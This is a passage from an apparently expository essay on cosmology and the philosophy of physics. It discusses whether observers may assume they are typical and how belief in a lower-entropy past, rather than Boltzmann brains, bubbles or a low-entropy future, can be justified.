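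Some theories of gravity try to use their laws to derive where in the universe's history observers live. *Entropy and the Typicality of Universes* points out that observers inside the universe must be on one side of the central time or the other. But someone who lives three days after it is on one side too, so this doesn't show that observers are far from it. *When scale is surplus* (2021) assigns arrows of time to observers near attractors, the states towards which histories converge. *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus* (2025) develops this into an explanation in which the theory has no arrow of time and one emerges only locally. Observers near an attractor are far from the central time, so this would answer the objection. But the 2021 paper leaves open how to recover the familiar arrows of heat and perception from the cosmological one. Until someone does, we can't tell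 whether observers like us must live near an attractor.

### May we assume that we are typical?

So far we have assumed that if naive evidential reasoning is right for most observers, it is probably right for us. The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki challenged such assumptions in *Are We Typical?* (2007). They consider two theories, one of which predicts intelligent beings in the atmosphere of Jupiter. Since Jupiter is far larger than the Earth, these beings would greatly outnumber humans. It would be absurd to reject the theory without looking at Jupiter, just because it makes humans untypical.

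Hartle and Srednicki use the term "selection fallacy" for the mistake of reasoning as if a random process had picked us from among all observers. If a random process had picked one intelligent being from the solar system and the result was human, this would be evidence against a large population of jovians. But no such process took place. People on Earth noticed that they existed and called themselves human. They argue that we can conclude from our data only that at least one place in the universe contains exactly those data.

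Their model universe goes through a series of cycles, each either red or blue. In every cycle there is a probability p that an observer exists. One theory says that all the cycles are red and another says that only some are. If a theory has R red cycles, the probability that somebody sees red at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᴿ.

Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, each containing an observer with probability p, and that all of them are red on one theory and only 10 on the other. If p is one in a million, seeing red favours the all-red theory by about 100 to 1. If p is one half, somebody almost certainly sees red on either theory, so the observation hardly favours either. Someone who assumes they are a typical observer would favour the all-red theory by 100 to 1 in both cases.

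Hartle and Srednicki accept that a person may prefer theories in which we are typical. They ask only that the person state this preference explicitly as a prior probability, the credence given to a theory before seeing the data.

The cosmologist Don Page replied within months in *Typicality Defended* (2007). He agrees that no random process selected us and that a theory isn't wrong merely because it makes us untypical, but he objects to reducing "we observe these data" to "these data exist somewhere". Suppose a theory predicts one region where observers see result A and 999 where they see result B. Both results certainly exist, so their probabilities of existing add up to 2. But an observer sees only one of them, so the probabilities of *observing* them must add up to 1, and reasonable values are 0.001 for A and 0.999 for B.

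Page calls using existence probabilities a cheat. A large and varied enough universe contains every possible set of data somewhere, so every theory of such a universe would fit our observations equally well.

In *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011), Alexander Vilenkin defends typicality with an example about a bet. People at a conference must bet on the colour of their own hats, which they cannot see, but they can see that about 80 percent of the other hats are white. If everyone assumes that they are typical and bets on white, about 80 percent win, compared with about half if they bet at random. Vilenkin adds that people should use whatever else they know, so if most women at the conference have black hats, a woman should bet on black.

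### Typical of which group?

The hat example assumes that people know which group to compare themselves with. In *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, the physicist Lee Smolin finds the assumption of typicality too ambiguous to be useful, because each of us is typical of some groups and not of others. Feraz Azhar shared some of these doubts. In *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015), Azhar argued that typicality might not be justified even in an ideal group of observers with identical information. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (Azhar 2016) added that it may not be the assumption that best predicts our data.

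Ten years later, Azhar supported typicality. In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) define the group as narrowly as possible, counting only observers who, at some instant, believe exactly the same things about themselves and their surroundings as you do now. Their rule is to make predictions as if you had been picked at random from that group. They argue that this rule maximises the expected fraction of observers who reach correct conclusions.

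The narrow group also avoids the problem with the jovians, because humans already know that they are not jovians and so never share a group with them. Azhar and colleagues change the story so that everyone lives on Earth and some people carry an undetectable "jovian gene". One theory predicts 100 million people without the gene and 100 billion with it, and the other predicts only the 100 million without it. By their principle, anyone who learned that they lacked the gene should then favour the theory without carriers by about 1,000 to 1, a conclusion that no longer looks absurd.

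One reply to the charge of a selection fallacy is a thought experiment in which someone makes five identical clones of a sleeping person and puts them in rooms numbered in the order of their creation. Each clone also gets a second number from 1 to 5, drawn at random. A clone who wakes up knows neither number. Only the second number is random, but bets on either number win equally often. If the experiment is repeated a hundred times, each clone ends up with two lists of numbers. Even if the clones pooled all their lists, they couldn't tell which kind came from the random draw.

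Azhar and colleagues borrow an example from Jaume Garriga and Vilenkin in which the right probability depends on who is estimating it. Half of all civilisations are large and half are small, nobody knows the size of their own, and each has one astronomer. An astronomer should put the chance of living in a large civilisation at one half. If large civilisations have a thousand times as many people as small ones, an ordinary citizen should put it at 99.9 percent. Garriga and Vilenkin's *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007) advises assuming that we are typical of any group we belong to unless we have evidence against it. The paper accepts that in practice we can define such groups using only a small part of what we know.

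### Counting observers in the expanding gas

A theory may allow several possible universes. Azhar and colleagues weight each by its probability and by the number of observers in it who share your beliefs. Their example is a theory with two possible universes, whose probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. The first contains one person with exactly your beliefs, who will have a heart attack within a day. The second contains two, one of whom will. Your chance of a heart attack is therefore

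(1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2) = 3/5.

Azhar and colleagues restrict their argument to finite universes and do not discuss the expanding gas, but we can apply their formula to it. Suppose we use the phase-space measure as the probability of each history and count only observers who know that the size is 100. The states of that size have a finite total weight, so we can calculate that 99.5 percent of these observers are near the minimum. Assuming that we are typical of them then supports naive evidential reasoning.

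But the phase-space measure is not a probability distribution over histories, because its total is infinite, and Azhar and colleagues require a theory to supply one. Suppose that in some theory the smallest size is random, with an average of 1, and larger values are exponentially rarer. Then fewer than one in 10⁴⁰ of the observers who know that the size is 100 are within 2 units of the minimum, and naive evidential reasoning is wrong for practically all of them. Any distribution that tapers off smoothly has the same effect once the gas is large enough. The bet on the hats also depends on a probability distribution, since it assumes a definite share of white hats.

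Typicality therefore doesn't decide the matter by itself. For observers with the same evidence, it gives opposite answers under different distributions of the smallest size, and the laws of motion don't specify which distribution to use.

Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, accept that predicting our future observations requires probabilities for which of the places containing our data is ours. They call these probabilities a xerographic distribution and test it together with the theory. One may choose a distribution that gives weight only to places close to a big bang, which would serve the same purpose as the Near Past Hypothesis. Chen worries that the Near Past Hypothesis may be too informative for a belief about where we are.

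Azhar and colleagues object that if we can freely choose a probability distribution over which observers we might be, almost any theory of a large universe becomes acceptable. The radiation left over from the big bang has a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Somewhere in a large enough universe, observers with otherwise identical evidence will measure 5 degrees, and a suitable distribution could place us among them. They compare this to being told that a million people each flipped a coin 20 times and assuming that you are the one who got 20 heads.

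## What can justify belief in a lower-entropy past

Naive evidential reasoning gets the past wrong in a universe with a lasting arrow of time, but this doesn't justify believing that we live in one. Philosophers and physicists have defended belief in a lower-entropy past in four ways. Some treat records such as fossils as evidence that comes before any theory of microstates, and some infer the past that would best explain the present. Others argue that doubting the past leaves us without reasons to believe the laws of physics, and still others treat the entropy of the early universe as one more piece of data.

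### Records before theory

Goldstein and colleagues base their argument on the order in which people learn things. We need a physical theory to work out which microstates fit the present macrostate, because the theory determines what a microstate is. For example, a list of particle positions and momenta doesn't describe a world of fields. We reach the theory by weighing evidence, and we draw other conclusions from the same evidence without using the theory. Finding a dinosaur bone with more bones nearby is evidence that dinosaurs existed, even for someone who has never heard of phase space, and it remains evidence once we have the theory. Goldstein and colleagues therefore give almost no weight to the overwhelming majority of microstates that fit the present macrostate, in which the bones formed by chance.

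This reasoning supports a more orderly past but leaves open how the universe began. Goldstein and colleagues note that it is consistent with both the Past Hypothesis and a universe that has a central time.

A sceptic can reply that the bones are evidence of dinosaurs only if they formed in the ordinary way, which is what is in dispute. Albert's account of records makes this worry precise. Stradis, in *Present Records of the Past Hypothesis*, illustrates it with a footprint on a beach, which shows that someone walked by only if the sand was smooth beforehand. Albert calls such an earlier condition a ready state. A Polaroid photo might show that the sand was smooth, but only if the paper was blank when it went into the camera. Each record therefore depends on an earlier ready state, and Albert ends the series at the low-entropy beginning of the universe, the "mother of all ready states". No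 record of that state can exist, because the record would have needed a still earlier ready state. Albert suggests that natural selection and everyday experience have instead given us a rough, partly unconscious familiarity with its consequences.

If Albert is right, anyone who trusts records already relies on a low-entropy past, so records are not independent evidence for one. Stradis instead explains records through correlations. Footprints and beach towels tend to occur together because somebody walked there earlier and left both. Correlated events regularly have a common source in the past, but hardly ever a matching one in the future. The dented grains of a single footprint are correlated in the same way, so together they make an earlier walker very probable, which is why a footprint is evidence of a person and not just of a disturbance in the sand. But we learned about these correlations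 from past experience, and Stradis also traces them to the initial state of the universe, so appealing to them doesn't answer someone who doubts both that experience and that initial state.

### The past that would explain the present

Lazarovici and Reichert begin with theory instead. They argue that if the laws make an arrow of time typical, we should infer the past by finding the best explanation of the present. They therefore look for the past that would make the present macrostate typical, the one with the highest P(present | past). For example, many history books describe a French emperor called Napoleon, which would be unsurprising if he existed. The naive method looks for the past that is typical given the present macrostate, the one with the highest P(past | present).

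By Bayes's theorem, the probability of a past given the present is proportional to P(present | past) multiplied by the prior probability of that past. We can see the effect of the prior in the box of 100 particles, all now in the left three quarters, by asking whether they were all in the left half 0.2 milliseconds ago. If they were, they are certain to be in the left three quarters now, because they have not had time to go further. Otherwise, the chance of finding them there now is about (3/4)¹⁰⁰.

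| | All in the left half | Not all in the left half |
|---|---|---|
| P(present given past) | 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Prior, by volume | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | almost exactly 1 |
| Prior × P(present given past) | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Prior, if we suspect a partition | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Prior × P(present given past) | 0.001 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ |

With the prior by volume, the odds are 4 × 10¹⁷ to one against the left half, as before. If we give a one in a thousand chance that someone had just pulled out a partition, the odds are three billion to one in favour of the left half. The first row is the same in both cases. Any prior for the partition above about 3 in 10 trillion makes the left half more likely.

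The prior matters just as much when it goes unnoticed. Stradis recounts an example of Albert's in which Bob finds a half-melted block of ice in a warm room and wonders how melted it was ten minutes ago. Bob knows that ice doesn't refreeze in warm rooms. He also assumes that quarter-melted and three-quarters-melted blocks are about equally common there, so he concludes that the block was a quarter melted. He bases that assumption on past experience of ice. If he had instead counted microstates, he would have concluded that the block was three quarters melted.

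P(present | past) alone cannot pick out the past we believe in, because other pasts make the present just as probable. The particles would also be certain to be in the left three quarters of the box now if they had all been in the left tenth, or if they had been spread through the box in one of the rare microstates that contract into the left three quarters. Dogramaci constructs this kind of rival for the universe by combining the denial of the Past Hypothesis with a complete statement of our evidence. Because the combination includes our evidence, it makes that evidence certain.

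Everyone would reject such a hypothesis because it is contrived. Dogramaci concludes that a good explanation must be simple as well as make the evidence likely, so a simple hypothesis must have a higher prior than its volume gives it. We cannot justify this by evidence alone, since evidence supports nothing until we have chosen a prior. For the Past Hypothesis to be the more probable hypothesis, simplicity must raise its prior, relative to its volume, by a factor of at least exp(10¹⁰¹). Lazarovici and Reichert say that their method does not fully explain why we know more about the past than the future.

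### Doubt that undermines itself

Albert argues that nobody can consistently use physics to doubt the past. To show that entropy was higher yesterday, a sceptic needs the laws of motion. We know these laws from experiments, which we know about from books, papers and memories. If the sceptic is right, these records formed by chance and give us no reason to believe the laws. Carroll uses the same argument against theories that imply we are probably Boltzmann brains, and calls such theories cognitively unstable.

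Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) make a related argument in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, the H theorem*. Laws connect the state of the world at one time with its state at another, so supporting them takes reliable records of other moments, not just data about a single one. Such records form only while entropy is rising, so someone who trusts them has good reason to think that entropy was rising before now. Without the records, a sceptic has no laws from which to calculate how often Boltzmann brains form. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst compare the sceptic to a prosecutor who shows the court a video of a suspect at the scene of a shooting but hides a second video, in which a robber takes the suspect's gun and fires it.

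Showing that an argument undermines itself does not show that its conclusion is false. Elga criticised Carroll's response in *Boltzmann Brains and Cognitive Instability* (2025), and Dogramaci finds the criticism compelling. Wolpert and colleagues also object to the response, using Bayes's theorem. Suppose that if our records are reliable, there is a 99 percent chance that we are Boltzmann brains, and that if we are Boltzmann brains, there is a 1 percent chance that our records are reliable. Then

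P(reliable) = P(brains) × 0.01/0.99,

which is at most about 1 percent. Anyone who accepts both steps should therefore distrust the records, and may still think that we are brains. To keep trusting the records, we have to reject one of the steps.

Albert's argument also justifies belief in only the part of the past that we need to learn the laws of physics. Wolpert and colleagues describe a universe that reached its lowest entropy by chance in the year 1000. Entropy has risen ever since, so every physics experiment of the last thousand years took place as recorded. The evidence for the laws is therefore sound, even though the Romans and the dinosaurs never existed.

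Dogramaci considers a variation on Albert's argument, in which an even spread of probability is a problem because it prevents us from learning. Suppose we give equal probability to every possible sequence of eleven coin tosses. After ten heads, only two sequences remain, so the chance of another head is still one half. By contrast, someone who initially thought there was a 1 percent chance that the coin had two heads would now be 91 percent sure of it. An even spread over microstates has a similar effect. However often we have found left and right shoes together, finding a left shoe in a bargain bin gives us no reason to expect the right one.

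Anyone who thinks that we can learn from experience must therefore start with a different prior, but Dogramaci points out that this prior need not include the Past Hypothesis. We could assume that a recent fluctuation produced the present state, and that if we have our current evidence, our scientific theory of the present and future is true. This prior lets us learn about everything except the distant past. It is absurdly contrived, but if we reject it for that reason, we are again relying on simplicity.

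### Which moment do we treat as known?

Wolpert and colleagues treat the entropy of the universe as a Markov process, a random process in which the probabilities for the next value depend only on the current value. They interpret Boltzmann's H theorem, a result about increasing entropy, as showing that this process works the same way in both directions of time and at every date. The theorem gives an entropy curve only once we specify the entropy at one or more moments. If we specify only the present entropy, we get the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. If we specify only the entropy at the big bang, we get the Past Hypothesis and, for the time since then, the second law. If we specify only the entropy in the year 1000, we get a universe in which the Romans never existed.

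A small model shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose that low-entropy macrostates take up 1 percent of phase space, medium ones 9 percent and high ones 90 percent. In the first half of history, there is a 90 percent chance that nothing changes, and otherwise the universe jumps to a random point in phase space. The same is true of the second half. The entropy halfway through history then has these probabilities:

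| What we treat as known | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy at the beginning | 90.1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| Medium entropy now | 0.1% | 90.9% | 9% |
| Both | 47.4% | 47.8% | 4.7% |

If we know only the present entropy, it is 90 times as likely to have been higher as lower halfway through. The same odds apply to a moment equally far in the future. If we know both values, low entropy is ten times as likely as high.

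Wolpert and colleagues argue that we should use all the data we consider reliable and therefore specify both moments. Doing so rules out the Boltzmann brain hypothesis but may not give us the ordinary second law. If changes in the small model are frequent, with only a 10 percent chance of none in each half of the interval, there is a 74 percent probability that entropy was high halfway through and has since fallen to its present level.

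Wolpert and colleagues conclude that our only reason for preferring the second law to the Boltzmann brain hypothesis is our confidence in observations of the big bang. Before astronomers made those observations, people should have thought the two equally probable. They also accuse supporters of the Past Hypothesis of ignoring the present entropy. This seems unfair, since Albert, Loewer and Chen take the present macrostate into account.

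The greater difficulty is that our data about the big bang are records too. Wolpert and colleagues accept that the only known way to show that records are reliable is to assume the second law, and that without some prior assumption we can establish neither the law nor the reliability of records. Their model also covers only universes in which entropy has a maximum and its present value alone determines the probabilities of its next value. The free gas meets neither condition. A gas that was smaller a billion years ago is almost certainly expanding now, so its past size helps to predict its future size even when we know its present size.

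### Boltzmann bubbles

The universe whose entropy began to rise in the year 1000 is an example of what Chen calls a Boltzmann bubble, a fluctuation large enough to contain the Earth, Jupiter and the Milky Way as we see them. In the basic version, the bubble's entropy is lowest now.

Most fluctuations of this size would look nothing like our world. One might contain Napoleon's left shoe but not his right, or a book about pyramids but no pyramids. Chen therefore counts only fluctuations whose macrostates could also have developed from a low-entropy beginning, and assumes we are equally likely to be any observer in them who has our experiences. The rival theory combines the Past Hypothesis with the Near Past Hypothesis.

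The two theories then give our present evidence the same probability, so the evidence cannot favour either. Chen also judges them about equally simple, since each needs an assumption about where we are. If these are the only candidates, we should give each a credence of about one half, and so think it about as likely as not that most of our beliefs about the past are false. If we are in a bubble, a photograph of you as a child shows someone who never existed, and you looked older five years ago than you do now.

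Chen defines the bubble by referring to the Past Hypothesis, but Chen and Dogramaci agree that this does not make the bubble theory the more complicated one. Similarly, calling something "the cause of" an event does not imply that the cause is more complicated than the event.

Albert could object that a bubble with its entropy minimum at the present destroys our evidence for physics. Chen answers by moving the minimum back 500 years, so that the whole scientific revolution took place and only our beliefs about the Middle Ages and earlier are false. Chen does not move it back further, to 501 years or 14 billion, because each extra year makes such fluctuations overwhelmingly rarer. The Sun alone gives off more than 10⁵³ k of entropy in a year, so a bubble that reaches back one more year is rarer by a factor of at least exp(10⁵³).

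The bubble may also seem suspicious because history changes character abruptly 500 years ago. Chen replies that the ordinary theory has turning points too, but further away. We also can't simply count the big bang as part of our evidence, because we infer it from theories, and nobody thinks we have comparable evidence about events 14 billion years from now.

Finally, fluctuations may be impossible in our universe. Chen points out that even someone 60 percent sure of this would have to split the remaining 40 percent evenly between the two theories, leaving a 20 percent credence in the bubble.

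Chen's argument depends most on the judgment that the theories are equally simple, which is hard to prove or refute. Someone who finds the Past Hypothesis much simpler can reject the bubble theory.

### The Future Hypothesis

Dogramaci argues, in a draft from August 2026, that this response leads to a different kind of scepticism. If the Past Hypothesis deserves a higher prior because it is simple, so does its mirror image, the Future Hypothesis, which says the universe will be in the same kind of low-entropy state as far in the future as the big bang is in the past. Because the laws are symmetric in time, a low-entropy future makes the present macrostate as likely as a low-entropy past does. The two hypotheses are compatible, and if both are true, entropy is at its highest today, and from now on adults will shrink into children and omelettes will turn back into eggs.

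Dogramaci's example is a frictionless pool table with most of the balls at one end. We would normally assume that somebody racked them there and a weak shot scattered them, but they could just as well be rolling towards a neat rack. If our only reason to believe in the earlier rack is that it makes the present arrangement likely, we have the same reason to believe in a later one.

We might object that we have watched ice melt, which a low-entropy past predicts better than a low-entropy future does. Dogramaci concedes this but replies that the two hypotheses don't compete. After we accept the Past Hypothesis and everything we have seen, we still have to choose between a low-entropy future and a high-entropy one. Both fit the evidence equally well, so we can choose between them only by their prior probabilities. If the Past Hypothesis gets a higher prior probability because it assigns low entropy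 to more of history, the low-entropy future should get the same increase.

Let v be the share of present microstates that came from the low-entropy beginning, which is at most about exp(−10¹⁰¹). Let B be the factor by which simplicity raises the prior of a microstate with that beginning. The share heading for a low-entropy end is also about v, and the share with both a low-entropy beginning and a low-entropy end is roughly v².

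| Special low-entropy states | Entropy now | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | at its lowest | 1 |
| Past only | rising | B × v |
| Future only | falling | B × v |
| Past and future | at its highest | (B × v)² |

To escape the bubble, we need B × v to be greater than one, but then its square, in the last row, is even greater. We could avoid this by allowing only one bonus for each universe, so that the last row becomes B × v². States with only a special past would then tie with states with only a special future, and melting ice would break the tie in favour of the past. But we would have to explain why simplicity justifies only one bonus when a universe has two special states.

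One of three other solutions Dogramaci identifies is to accept any consistent set of prior beliefs as rational, but then a flat-earther's beliefs would be as reasonable as ours.

We could also extrapolate from the increase in entropy that we observe. This requires two bold steps, first from things like melting ice to the whole universe today, then to its entire history. Nobody has measured the entropy of the universe, and much of that entropy is in black holes. Boltzmann's argument would also lose much of its importance, because we could predict rising entropy without it. Someone who extrapolates this way could give a low prior to any entropy curve that changes direction, which would exclude both the bubble and the Future Hypothesis. Dogramaci thinks the idea deserves development but is not optimistic about it.

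Dogramaci's "least bad" option is to deny that the laws are symmetric in time. In collapse theories of quantum mechanics, for example, the quantum state changes abruptly at random moments, and the laws give probabilities for later states but not for earlier ones. If the laws are like this, we can't apply Boltzmann's argument to the past. Dogramaci is uneasy about drawing a concrete conclusion about physics from a wish to avoid scepticism. Albert maintains that collapse theories also need the Past Hypothesis. Giving up Boltzmann's argument removes a reason to believe that entropy was higher in the past without giving us a reason to believe that it was lower.

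### If an arrow of time is typical

Chen sets aside the model of Carroll and Jennifer Chen, and Dogramaci doesn't discuss universes in which all or nearly all histories have an arrow of time. Neither says whether such a universe escapes these problems, so the analysis that follows is our own.

Such a universe avoids the Future Hypothesis. A free gas that has started to expand never contracts again, so no state of the gas has both a low-entropy past and a low-entropy future. The share of such states is therefore zero rather than v², and no bonus for simplicity can raise it. The same holds for a gravitating universe with zero or positive energy, apart from fluctuations in its entropy. That leaves a choice between a special past and a special future, and the melting ice settles it in favor of a special past.

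The bubble is harder to exclude. Without an equilibrium, there can be no fluctuation out of equilibrium, but a history may still have had its central time 500 years ago. Counting by volume still favours a recent central time, but the sceptic now has less reason to count this way, because an infinite total volume cannot be normalised to give probabilities over histories.

Suppose we assume only that a larger smallest size is never more probable than a smaller one, and that equal stretches of any history count equally. In the simplified gas, a state of size y at time x belongs to a history whose smallest size is y − x². This is largest at x = 0, so states near the central time cannot be more probable than states further from it. Since x runs from −√y to √y, the share of states of size y within 2 units of the central time is at most

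4/(2√y) = 2/√y.

This is 20 percent at size 100, 2 percent at size 10,000 and 0.2 percent at size 1,000,000, compared with 99.5 percent when we count by volume.

This assumption is much weaker than the Past Hypothesis because it does not specify an initial macrostate or imply that the smallest size was especially small. But it is still an assumption about priors, and someone who insists on counting by volume will reject it.

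In such a universe, we also have to take less on trust. A few centuries of reliable records are enough to learn the laws, and even a believer in the 500-year bubble accepts those records. If the laws make a long arrow of time typical, and if a larger minimum size is not more probable, we can infer a past far longer than the one we assumed. We don't know whether our universe is like this. If its entropy has a maximum and time has no end, we face both the bubble and the Future Hypothesis again.
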